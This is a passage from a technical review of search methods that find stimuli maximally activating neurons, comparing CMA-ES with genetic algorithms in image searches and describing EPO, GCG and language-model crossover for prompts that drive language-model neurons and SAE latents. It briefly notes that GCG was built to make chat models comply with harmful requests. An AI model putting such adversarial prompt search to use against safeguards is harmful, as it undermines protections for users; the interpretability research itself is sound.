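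where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. They used $\alpha=0$, $0.2$ and $0.5$. The last two are comparable to the noise in Xiao and Kreiman's simulated spike counts, where the standard deviation was 22% of a 20-spike response and 45% of a 5-spike response. But in spike counts the relative noise is larger for weak responses, which makes the start of a search harder.

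To compare units with different activation ranges, Wang and Ponce divided each result by the highest activation that any search had reached on that unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.699 and Diagonal-CMA 0.677. The next best optimizer reached 0.352, and random search 0.139. Another version of CMA-ES, RescaledCMA, scored only 0.159.

The noisy scores in this first test are hard to interpret because the software recorded the noisy readings, not the true activations. In the earliest ResNet layer, the average score for CMA-ES rose from 0.478 without noise to 0.809 at the highest noise level, probably because noise inflated the maximum reading. In the noise-free runs, which avoid this problem, CMA-ES and Diagonal-CMA took the top two places in all ten layers. However, both divided their 3,000 images into more generations than the other optimizers did, so some of their advantage may come from updating more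 often.

The first test did not include a genetic algorithm. In a second test, Wang and Ponce compared the genetic algorithm of Ponce and colleagues with three versions of CMA-ES, each using 75 generations of 40 images. They ran every method five times on each of 70 AlexNet units at each noise level, for 1,050 searches per method. This time they recorded true activations. The table averages their results over seven layers and includes SphereCMA, an optimizer they designed afterwards.

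| Optimizer | No noise | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | Overall | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 16.6 |
| Original CMA-ES | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 97.0 |
| Cholesky-CMA | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 42.4 |
| Diagonal-CMA | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| SphereCMA | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 25.4 |

Overall, Cholesky-CMA reached 167% of the genetic algorithm's score. The figure was 196% without noise, 152% at the lower noise level and 146% at the higher one. The gap narrowed because noise affected Cholesky-CMA more. Compared with no noise, the higher level lowered its score by 42% and the genetic algorithm's by 22%. The gap also varied by layer, and without noise Cholesky-CMA's score was 1.6 times the genetic algorithm's in conv2 and 2.3 times in fc8.

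These results partly agree with those of Xiao and Kreiman, who also found that the genetic algorithm fell behind in late layers when scores were exact. When scores were noisy, however, no alternative beat it in their tests. One difference is that they allowed 10,000 images rather than 3,000, and on the goldfish unit the genetic algorithm kept improving until about the 6,000th. The lower limit favors methods that improve quickly, even if a slower one would eventually catch up. Fast improvement is itself an advantage in a brain experiment.

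### Testing CMA-ES in monkeys

Wang and Ponce then ran Cholesky-CMA and the genetic algorithm on the same sites in two monkeys. They mixed the pictures from both searches in each session, so that a change in the recording would affect both equally. They left out two of the 14 experiments because neither method raised the firing rate significantly in them.

For the other 12 experiments, they divided each generation's average firing rate by the highest average that Cholesky-CMA reached in that experiment. In the final generation, Cholesky-CMA averaged 0.908, about 45% higher than the genetic algorithm's 0.628. This is close to its 46% advantage on network units at the higher noise level.

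Lucky readings matter much less when scores are averaged over a whole generation than when single best images are compared. But the average also depends on how varied the generation is. If the genetic algorithm's final generation still contained many poor images, its best images may have scored closer to Cholesky-CMA's best than the averages suggest. Dividing by Cholesky-CMA's best rate does not bias the comparison within an experiment, because both methods' scores are divided by the same number.

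### Why CMA-ES does well

The shape of the CMA-ES cloud barely changes in this problem, so the method's advantage does not come from the covariance adaptation it is named for. For codes of 4,096 numbers, the matrix $C$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a search has only 3,000 scores to estimate them from. The standard learning rates $c_1$ and $c_2$ are therefore extremely small, proportional to $1/d^2$ for codes of $d$ numbers.

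Wang and Ponce measured the shape of the cloud at the end of each search. From their figures, its longest axis was about 0.14% longer than its shortest in the original CMA-ES and 0.009% longer in Cholesky-CMA. The difference was 6% in Diagonal-CMA, which learns faster. Diagonal-CMA did better than the others in early layers but not in deeper ones. Wang and Ponce suggest that early units respond to changes in fewer directions, so stretching the cloud along the axes may work better for them.

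CMA-ES with an almost perfectly round cloud closely resembles the NES version that Xiao and Kreiman tested, which also used a single width for all directions. They report that NES performed much worse when each entry had its own width. Yet NES never beat their genetic algorithm under noise, while CMA-ES clearly beat the genetic algorithm used by Ponce and colleagues. The two methods weight codes and adjust the step size differently, and the studies also differ in the number of evaluations and the genetic algorithm's settings. Running NES and CMA-ES under the same conditions would show whether the difference between them explains the conflicting results.

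Wang and Ponce next looked at the path of the centre through code space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. One direction accounted for more than 60% of the variation in a typical path, and five accounted for nearly 90%. It would be easy to conclude that the neuron had steered the search along a few meaningful directions. But a long random walk in many dimensions produces the same pattern, with the $k$-th direction accounting for a share of

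$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

and searches that received pure noise as scores showed it too.

The directions in which a search moves are a better sign of guidance. Some changes to a DeePSiM code alter the picture greatly, while most have hardly any visible effect. Among the 800 directions with the largest effects, searches on network units moved further along those that changed the picture more, with a correlation of 0.74. In 264 monkey experiments the correlation was only 0.32, and two sets of noise-driven searches from the same starting codes gave 0.20 and 0.22. Much of the correlation in monkeys therefore appears even without a neuron to guide the search.

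CMA-ES need not identify these directions in advance. Selection can act only on changes that affect the picture, so the centre of the search distribution moves toward higher activation along the informative directions and drifts at random along the rest.

The other part of the explanation is that the pictures in a generation become more alike. In DeePSiM, making a code longer without changing its direction mainly raises the picture's contrast. The pattern depends on the direction, so the angle between two codes predicts how different their pictures look better than the distance between them does. For two codes drawn from a round cloud, the angle $\theta$ is approximately given by

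$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+d\,\sigma^2}$$

The centre starts at zero, so the first codes are about 90° apart. By generation 75, codes were about 395 long and $\sigma$ had fallen from 3.0 to 2.3. The formula then gives an angle of about 29°, in line with the 0.50 radians (also about 29°) that Wang and Ponce measured. If $\sigma$ had stayed at 3.0 with codes of that length, the angle would be 36°, so most of the narrowing comes from the longer codes rather than the smaller step size. The paper's project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, describes this automatic narrowing as crucial to good performance.

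The codes grow longer mainly because of random drift. A random walk's distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and codes in the noise-driven searches reached a length of 391, nearly the 395 reached for real units. The narrowing therefore depends mostly on how many generations have passed, and would happen even if the search made no progress.

### SphereCMA and its problem with noise

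Wang and Ponce built SphereCMA to test this explanation. It never adapts the cloud's shape, and it keeps every code at a length of 300, so all pictures have fairly high contrast from the start. One generation runs as follows:

1. Score the codes and compute a weighted average of the better half, using the logarithmic weights given earlier.
2. Rescale the average to a length of 300, which places it on the surface of a sphere.
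3. Move the centre along the surface towards this point, and continue past it for half that distance again.
4. For each new code, choose a random direction $v$ at right angles to the centre and travel along the surface by an angle $\varphi_t$:

$$z=300\left(\frac{m}{\|m\|}\cos\varphi_t+\frac{v}{\|v\|}\sin\varphi_t\right)$$

5. Add the centre itself to the new generation.

The angle $\varphi_t$ shrinks on a fixed schedule, which replaces the narrowing that drift causes in CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce tried two schedules and tuned both with an automated search. The exponential schedule did better and is the version in the table.

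Without noise, SphereCMA scored 0.86 and Cholesky-CMA scored 0.73. This supports the claim that adapting the cloud's shape is unnecessary here. The result is weaker evidence about the shrinking step, because SphereCMA also changes the length of the codes and how the centre moves. Running SphereCMA with a constant angle would show how much the shrinking contributes.

The advantage disappears under noise. At $\alpha=0.2$, SphereCMA did not differ significantly from any of the three CMA versions, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it was significantly worse than Diagonal-CMA. Its overall lead of 7% over Cholesky-CMA comes entirely from the noise-free runs. Diagonal-CMA had a higher average than SphereCMA at low noise, 0.56 against 0.53, although the project page describes SphereCMA as the best algorithm there too.

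Wang and Ponce leave the cause open. One possibility is step 3, in which the centre moves 1.5 times as far as the average of the selected codes would take it. Hansen describes a similar setting for CMA-ES,

$$m'=m+c_m\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,(x_{(i)}-m)$$

and notes that values of $c_m$ below 1 can help on noisy functions. With a smaller $c_m$, the search can spread its test codes more widely without moving the centre any further. The true differences between the codes are then larger compared with the noise. SphereCMA's value of 1.5 goes in the opposite direction, so noise in the ranking moves the centre further. Repeating the noisy tests with a value below 1 would check this.

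### How fair was the comparison?

Wang and Ponce tuned Cholesky-CMA's starting step size and how often it updates its matrix, but ran the genetic algorithm with the settings that Ponce and colleagues had used in monkeys. The comparison could therefore overstate the advantage of CMA-ES. Xiao and Kreiman found that most settings work about equally well, which is some evidence against a large overstatement. But they tested this with 10,000 images, and a setting that makes little difference by then could still matter at 3,000.

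Selection is the most likely example. The monkey version's mild selection guards against noisy readings but slows improvement. Stricter selection would probably have helped the genetic algorithm in the noise-free runs, where scores were exact and its deficit was largest. The 146% figure at high noise is a fairer comparison because those conditions are closer to the ones Ponce and colleagues designed their settings for.

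Contrast may also favour CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce note that pictures with higher contrast usually excite neurons more, and random drift alone gives CMA-ES codes a length of about 390. The genetic algorithm takes much smaller steps. Even if a code's lineage mutated in every one of 75 generations, the mutations would add up to a length of only about 206. Starting codes and selection can add to this, but the genetic algorithm's final codes were probably still shorter, and their pictures lower in contrast. Part of CMA-ES's advantage could therefore come from contrast rather than a better pattern. Rescaling both sets of final codes to the same length and scoring them again would measure this.

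In the first benchmark, all 12 optimizers used default settings, and CMA-ES scored about twice as high as the best optimizer outside the CMA family. CMA-ES therefore needs no special tuning to do well, but the benchmark did not test how well a tuned genetic algorithm would do. One could test this by tuning both methods on one set of units, with the same number of trial runs for each, and then comparing them on other units.

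The monkey results are the most relevant to a laboratory already using the genetic algorithm of Ponce and colleagues. They provide an estimate of how much the laboratory would gain by switching to Cholesky-CMA, whether or not a better genetic algorithm is possible.

### Later use of CMA-ES

Both methods are still in use. Gifford and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in 2025 to search for pictures that separate V1 from V4. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used CMA-ES throughout, so they did not repeat the comparison with a genetic algorithm. The 12 earlier monkey experiments remain the main direct comparison on living neurons.

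In the 2026 experiments, CMA-ES with DeePSiM raised the firing rate significantly in all 10 sessions in V1, 37 of 38 in V4 and 67 of 106 in posterior IT. The lower success rate in IT shows that some neurons are still hard to search, even with a faster optimizer. Successful searches were quick, reaching 80% of their total gain after an average of 10 generations in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in posterior IT. At 25 to 40 pictures per generation, 22 generations require 550 to 880 pictures, which is below the 1,000 to 3,000 that Wang and Ponce give as the usual limit for one experiment.

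For some of the DeePSiM searches, Wang and Ponce used HessianCMA, which searches only the 500 or so directions that visibly change the picture. They report that it matches the results of searching all 4,096 dimensions while using fewer images. Reducing the search to 500 dimensions also makes the standard learning rates for the cloud's shape about 67 times larger, but these rates are so low at 4,096 dimensions that the shape may still change little during one session.

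CMA-ES also needs a different step size for each image generator. In the same experiments, Wang and Ponce (2022) used BigGAN, which turns codes of 256 numbers into realistic pictures of objects. A starting $\sigma$ of 3.0 works for DeePSiM, but for BigGAN they recommend a value between 0.06 and 0.12, which is 25 to 50 times smaller. They also warn that increasing the norm of a BigGAN code changes what the picture shows, not just its contrast, so random drift can push the search towards certain kinds of picture whatever the neuron prefers. For such generators they advise exploring different norms during the search, which rules out SphereCMA because it keeps the norm fixed.

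## Evolving prompts for a language-model neuron

CMA-ES works on image codes because averaging them produces another usable code, but averaging prompts doesn't produce text a language model can process. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues built for language models, therefore keeps whole prompts and changes them one token at a time. Unlike the image searches, it uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. It also returns a range of prompts instead of a single best one, from readable text that activates the neuron moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly.

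### Scoring a prompt

An image generator confines a search to things that look like pictures. EPO has no generator, so it subtracts a penalty for unlikely text. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad h_i=-\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 in 50,000 adds 10.8. The average of the $h_i$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up to lower it by one unit.

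Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, Pythia-12B's training data, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat any text below 6 as something that could plausibly occur in the Pile. They often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 6 is a perplexity of about 400.

The model that scores fluency can differ from the one that contains the neuron, provided both split text into the same tokens. Using larger models to score fluency produced prompts that people found easier to understand, but Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B in both roles for simplicity.

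No single $\lambda$ suits every neuron. A penalty that dominates the score of a neuron whose activation peaks at 3 is negligible for one that peaks at 70, and some experimenters need more readable prompts than others. EPO avoids choosing one value by using eight at once, from 0.1 to 10, each 1.93 times the one before.

### One generation

The population has eight places, one for each $\lambda$, and starts with eight prompts of 12 random tokens. Each generation then runs as follows:

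1. For each prompt, compute the slope of the score for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the most promising slopes. This leaves 6,144 possible swaps per prompt, out of about 600,000.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt. For each variant, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants to get their true activations and cross-entropies.
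5. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$.

A full search repeats this 300 times. The slopes include the fluency term, so the shortlist can contain tokens that help mainly by making the text more natural.

In their rough experience, Thompson and colleagues got faster convergence but much less fluent prompts when they shortened the shortlist. They used a shortlist of 32 tokens instead of 512 in their work on attacking language models. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the search, but they did not tune any of the settings systematically.

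With one place and $\lambda=0$, step 5 keeps only the variant with the highest activation. This is greedy selection, and the resulting program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with harmful requests. Its selection rule is slightly looser than the greedy rule described earlier, because the best of the 32 variants replaces the parent even when the parent's activation is higher.

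EPO's published description has the same feature, so the population can lose a good prompt. The program evidently records good prompts as it runs, since the results for one neuron list 12 prompts from a single run with a population of eight.

### Eight winners from one pool

A run on neuron 5 in layer 27 of Pythia-12B shows how the eight values of $\lambda$ divide up the candidates. The table gives the seven prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for this neuron, and its last column shows which values of $\lambda$ each prompt would win if these seven were the whole pool.

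| | Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Wins at $\lambda$ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.21 | – |
| 2 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 2.7, 5.2, 10 |
| 3 | wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 1.4 |
| 4 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 0.72 |
| 5 | wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 4.61 | – |
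| 6 | naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 7.09 | 0.37 |
| 7 | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | 0.10, 0.19 |

No prompt in the table beats another on both activation and fluency. Such a set is called a Pareto frontier, and it shows how much fluency the experimenter gives up for each gain in activation. Going from prompt 1 to prompt 2 adds 2.4 units of activation with almost no loss of fluency, while going from prompt 5 to prompt 6 adds half as much and turns the text into nonsense.

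Prompts 1 and 5 don't score highest at any of the eight values of $\lambda$ because prompt 1 does so only above 15, and prompt 5 only between 0.49 and 0.57. Adding values in those ranges would select both prompts, but some useful prompts would still never score highest. For example, a prompt with an activation of 3.5 and a cross-entropy of 5.6 would belong on this frontier, but either prompt 5 or prompt 6 outscores it at every $\lambda$ because it lies below the straight line between them.

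Prompt 2 fills three places and prompt 7 fills two. Thompson and colleagues also tried allowing each prompt only one place, and report that this worked substantially worse, though they give no figures. One likely reason is that some places then go to prompts that are worse by those places' own scores. Allowing repeats also gives strong prompts more variants, 96 for a prompt in three places instead of 32. The extra variants are useful because each tries one random swap from a shortlist of thousands. Filling all eight places instead of one raises a prompt's chance of trying any particular shortlisted swap in a generation from 0.5% to about 4%.

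The drawback is a loss of diversity, since a single prompt can take over the population in one generation, far faster than under any of the tournaments described earlier.

### Starting again from one prompt

Thompson and colleagues found that both GCG and EPO often got stuck in local optima, so EPO restarts every 30 generations. It draws a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that scores best at that value. The frontier is much worse immediately afterwards, because it has shrunk to one prompt, but within 10 generations the prompts all along it are typically much better.

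In the seven-prompt example, a restart would keep prompt 2 with a probability of 86%, prompt 3 with 13% and prompt 4 with 1%. It would never keep prompt 6 or 7, the two with activations above 4. So a restart takes the search from high-scoring gibberish back to fairly fluent text, and the search has to raise the activation again from there. This can help it escape a poor local maximum, but it doesn't add variety, because all eight places then descend from the same prompt. A search that began in a poor region may stay there.

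The neuron's scale also affects which prompt survives. If activations were ten times larger, the same range of $\lambda$ would mostly keep high-activation prompts. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit targets on roughly the same scale as the cross-entropy, and that other targets need different settings or rescaled scores.

They report no runs without restarts, so how much the restarts help is unknown. *ContextBench* found that EPO often got stuck even with restarts.

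### What fluency costs

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six Pythia-12B neurons, which they had not picked for any known behaviour. The table compares the highest activation among prompts with perplexity below 100 (cross-entropy below 4.6) with the highest at any perplexity.

| Layer and neuron | Best fluent prompt | Best prompt overall | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
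| 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
| 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
| 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

The cut-off matters a great deal for the layer-7 neuron. The next prompt on its frontier has a perplexity of 112, barely over the limit, and an activation of 1.98, nine times that of the last prompt within the limit. This is a practical reason to return the whole frontier, because an experimenter who had fixed the limit in advance would have concluded that fluent text hardly affects this neuron.

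For the layer-17 neuron, most of the listed prompts resemble "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with "Museum", "Books" or "Underground" in place of "Theater". These prompts came from one run and differ by only a few tokens, so they are almost certainly closely related. Together they are little better evidence than a single prompt would be that the neuron detects writing about television.

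To test which tokens in a winning prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. For the layer-2 neuron, only tokens near the end of the prompt mattered much. The neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens.

EPO can also search for text that makes the model predict a chosen next word. When the word was "dog", Thompson and colleagues had to reject every prompt that contained it, because otherwise the search often produced prompts that repeated the word. With those prompts excluded, one of the better prompts began with "canine".

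### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, and the top activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the top activations ranged from 0 to 8.6, so at least one run found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron.

Nearly all of the strongest prompts contain a phrase that introduces an example, usually at the end. The table shows the last few words of some of them.

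| Ending of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| ( For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| ). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |
| (* ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |

The Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspellings show that the neuron does not depend on one exact string. Thompson and colleagues also point to prompts that combine phrases, such as "ie example", and suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and responds more when more than one are present.

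The published prompts give only mixed support for this. The prompt with the highest activation contains "example" only once, and at similar fluency, the ordinary "so for example" activates the neuron more than "ie example, if". But the rest of the text also varies between prompts, which may explain these differences. A fair test would add or remove the second phrase while keeping the other tokens fixed.

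Thompson and colleagues found many unrelated prompts that drive the neuron to an activation of about 5, but above that level the triggers are almost always example phrases. The runs that ended lower had probably settled on one of the other triggers. Someone who ran EPO once and got 2.4 might have described the neuron quite differently, with no sign in the result that stronger triggers existed.

More runs do not always clarify what a neuron does. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responds to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and to "depending". These are mixed together even among its strongest prompts. EPO reached higher activations than the best dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues still could not easily say what the neuron does.

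### Searching against scanning

Even fairly fluent EPO prompts, with a cross-entropy of about 4, activated the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the dataset examples, which were the top 64 from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But the prompts came from 60 runs, and a single run could have done much worse than the dataset examples.

To test more targets, Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's residual stream, the list of 5,120 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They took 50 directions at each of seven layers. Some directions are much easier to match than others, so they first scored 1,024 random prompts on each one and expressed every later result as

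$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how closely the activations line up with the direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts.

On these directions, EPO did better than a dataset scan when it could use any prompt. When EPO's prompts had to be fluent, with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, though the two sets of results largely overlapped. EPO had more difficulty in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

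Both methods far outperformed random prompts. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean would take about a trillion random draws. A normal distribution gives about 30 trillion, but nobody knows whether the distribution remains normal that far from the mean.

The comparison at matched fluency was not quite even. The limit applied only to EPO, on the grounds that text from the Pile is natural by definition. But if cross-entropies are roughly normal, about 2% of the Pile's 12-token passages exceed 6, and the most extreme results of a scan may well include some of them. EPO also seems to have had only one run per direction here, compared with 60 on the "example" neuron. A few more runs per direction might have reversed such a small difference, though they would have taken proportionately more computing time.

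### Words made of two tokens

EPO has particular trouble with words that the model splits into two tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to "cannabis", which the model splits into "canna" and "bis", and the current prompt has "red wine" in that position. The figures below are invented.

| Change to the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
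| A harmless swap elsewhere | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.60 |
| "canna wine" | 2.0 | 4.8 | −2.8 | 1.52 |
| "red bis" | 2.2 | 4.9 | −2.7 | 1.71 |
| "cannabis" | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 5.59 |

The full word is much better than anything else, but EPO can only reach it through one of the halves. At $\lambda=1$ both halves score lower than a harmless swap, because they make the text less fluent without raising the activation enough. The pair $x$ and $y$ in the earlier token example posed the same problem, except that here each half lowers the score on its own.

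Low values of $\lambda$ can avoid this problem. At $\lambda=0.1$ fluency hardly counts, so "red bis" scores higher than the harmless swap and may survive. If a later generation then replaces "red" with "canna", the finished word also scores best at $\lambda=1$ and spreads to the places that reward fluent text. Thompson and colleagues say that having several penalty strengths helps EPO avoid local optima, and this is one way it could do so. It works only if one half of the word raises the activation a little by itself and the right token gets on to the shortlist at each step.

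Changing two neighbouring tokens at once would avoid the half-word stage, but there are too many combinations to try at random. Even with 512 shortlisted tokens per position, a 12-token prompt has about 2.9 million possible changes to neighbouring pairs, and the search scores only 256 variants per generation. Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens. Insertion would let it add a token without overwriting a useful one, but it would still add a two-token word one half at a time. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, the two extensions in *ContextBench*, change several tokens together by taking new text from a language model.

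### Adapting EPO to SAE latents

In 2024 another group applied EPO to SAE latents in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They began by running the original program on a GPT-2 latent that seems to respond to text about legalization. The first run produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any example in the dataset. However, the dataset had only about 3 million tokens, less than 1% of what Thompson and colleagues scanned for the "example" neuron, so its highest activation was not difficult to exceed.

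For Gemma they wrote their own version, which makes larger and more varied changes:

- It draws each replacement token from the model's own predictions for that position, at a random temperature between 0 and 2.
- In 80% of cases it draws only from tokens on the gradient's shortlist. In the other 20% it ignores the gradient.
- Besides the one token it always replaces, it replaces every other token with a probability of 1.5 divided by the prompt's length.
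- With a probability of 10%, it also swaps a token from one position to another.

It also searches for much longer.

| Setting | Original EPO | SAE version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per prompt | 12 | 20 |
| Values of $\lambda$ | 8, from 0.1 to 10 | 8, from 1 to 20 |
| Variants per prompt | 32 | 128 |
| Generations | 300 | 750 |
| Variants scored in total | 76,800 | 768,000 |

In a 20-token prompt, after the first replacement, each other token has a 7.5% chance of being replaced too, so about 77% of variants involve two or more replacements. A single step can therefore insert a two-token word. This may not help much, though, if the program computes the model's predictions before it changes anything, as its description suggests. The second token would then be drawn from predictions of what follows the old first token, "red", where "bis" is very unlikely.

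The score changes with nearly every change to a prompt, even though the latent itself is zero for almost every input. It measures how closely the model's activations line up with the latent's decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds the activations, and it leaves out the threshold. But the latent's real activation depends on different weights, so a prompt can score well without activating the latent strongly. This may be why some prompts contained tokens that did not fit. For example, one prompt for a latent that responds to repeated tokens included "shenan" only once.

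The fluency term also favored a few odd fragments, such as "increa" and "secon", at the very start of a text. Gemma gave them high probability there, which lowered the cross-entropy, so the search filled the first position with them. The group solved this by putting the usual opening of a chat message before every prompt.

Most of the resulting prompts were what one would expect from the dataset examples. The exception was a latent that the group had thought responded to statements that something is prohibited. Its prompts were mostly about meetings, and the group concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

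They also tried to activate two latents at once, the legalization latent and one for Wonder Woman. This worked only after they made the fluency penalty very weak.

### Which changes help?

The group did not compare its version with the original EPO on the same latents or switch off the new moves one at a time. Its version also scores ten times as many variants, so any improvement in the prompts could come from the extra variants rather than the new moves.

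Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared several searches on 486 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B in *ADAPT*. Their EPO kept a population of six prompts and ran for 50 generations. Half of its changes were gradient-guided swaps, 20% were swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and the rest were insertions and deletions. They also ran GCG as six separate greedy searches, with the same total number of variants as EPO, and took the best result, which had a higher activation than EPO's on 63.2% of the latents.

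Cardoso and colleagues blame EPO's selection rule, which lets minor variations of one prompt fill the whole population, so that EPO behaves like a single greedy search that spends part of its effort on fluency. Separate searches have a clear advantage because results depend heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues started several greedy searches from the same prompt, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20% of the latent's highest activation on the dataset.

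EPO can still be the better method for some purposes. Cardoso and colleagues ranked prompts by activation alone, which is all that GCG optimizes, and their version of EPO evaluated only an eighth as many variants as the original. *ContextBench* counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and under that restriction EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents.

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found that stronger penalties lowered the activations on a set of 50 mostly difficult latents. Three raters then judged prompts for 60 latents, and those from GCG with $\lambda=1$ were no easier to interpret than those without a penalty. Interpretability did correlate with activation, at 0.65 for plain GCG. These results challenge the reasoning behind EPO, though they may apply only to weak penalties. Most of these latents came from the last three layers, where activations are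 usually largest, so a $\lambda$ of 1 may have changed the text very little.

Another of their experiments bears on the decision to ignore the gradient in 20% of cases. For prompts from earlier searches on 50 latents, they tried 64 swaps from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and 64 from the model's predictions. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, but the top tokens produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. Many of the predicted tokens that improved the prompt ranked poorly by gradient, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. The shortlist is therefore good at finding the occasional large gain, but it misses many smaller ones that the model's predictions can supply.

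This supports mixing the two sources of tokens. It isn't evidence for or against the random temperature, the swapped positions or the replacement of several tokens at once, because every variant in the experiment changed a single token. Of these, replacing several tokens has the clearest purpose. A natural test would use latents whose dataset examples centre on a two-token word, and give the versions with and without it the same number of variants.

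## Language models as the source of new candidates

Replacing several tokens at once helps only if the new tokens belong together. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random pair of tokens spells a particular two-token word, such as "cannabis", once in 2.5 billion draws. A language model given the rest of a sentence about medicines might generate it once in a thousand attempts. That second figure is invented, but even if the true rate were far lower, the model would still produce the word much more often than random draws would. The model also generates both tokens together, so the search doesn't have to pass through a candidate that contains only half the word.

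The advantage of using a language model grows with longer phrases. Suppose a neuron responds to polite refusals and the current prompt is a weather report. If the search changes one token at a time, every intermediate text has to survive selection, and most make no sense. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence at once, so the search scores only the finished version.

These jumps tend to produce ordinary text, because a language model mostly writes what people write. One of the strongest prompts for the "example" neuron ended in "for EX'd example", which a model asked for natural sentences would hardly ever produce. This is a reason to keep small edits in the search as well.

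### Crossover by example

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, write a few parents one after another and let a language model continue the list. The next item is the child:

$$x_{\text{child}}\sim p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\,\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the parents and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the model's distribution over continuations. The operation is mutation when $k=1$ and crossover when $k>1$.

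Swapping tokens between "for example, the dog" and "such as in Paris" can only produce words already in those two parents. Given both, a language model might continue with "for instance, near Rome", which also introduces an example but uses mostly different words.

Meyerson and colleagues compare their method to CMA-ES and similar algorithms. CMA-ES adjusts its distribution over many generations, whereas a language model forms one from a few parents in a single pass, because it has already learned from its training text which variations make sense. But the model continues the pattern in its input, so a population of near-identical prompts will probably produce more similar ones.

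The experimenter can also add instructions, such as a request to correct the grammar. Most of the language-model searches that Meyerson and colleagues list from 2022 and 2023 do this.

### Two extensions of EPO

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues built two extensions of EPO for *ContextBench*, their benchmark for writing fluent text that activates a chosen target. Both make EPO's usual one-token edits but interrupt them at fixed intervals.

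EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI:

1. Run EPO for 50 generations.
2. Send GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation.
3. Ask it for new texts. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, one should stay close to the top prompt, and others should try different guesses about what activates the latent.
4. Trim the new texts to the length of the search's prompts and continue EPO from them.

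GPT-4o receives no description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from EPO's prompts. If the best prompt were "torn ligament striker hamstring", GPT-4o might write a sentence about an injured footballer, and EPO would then refine that sentence token by token.

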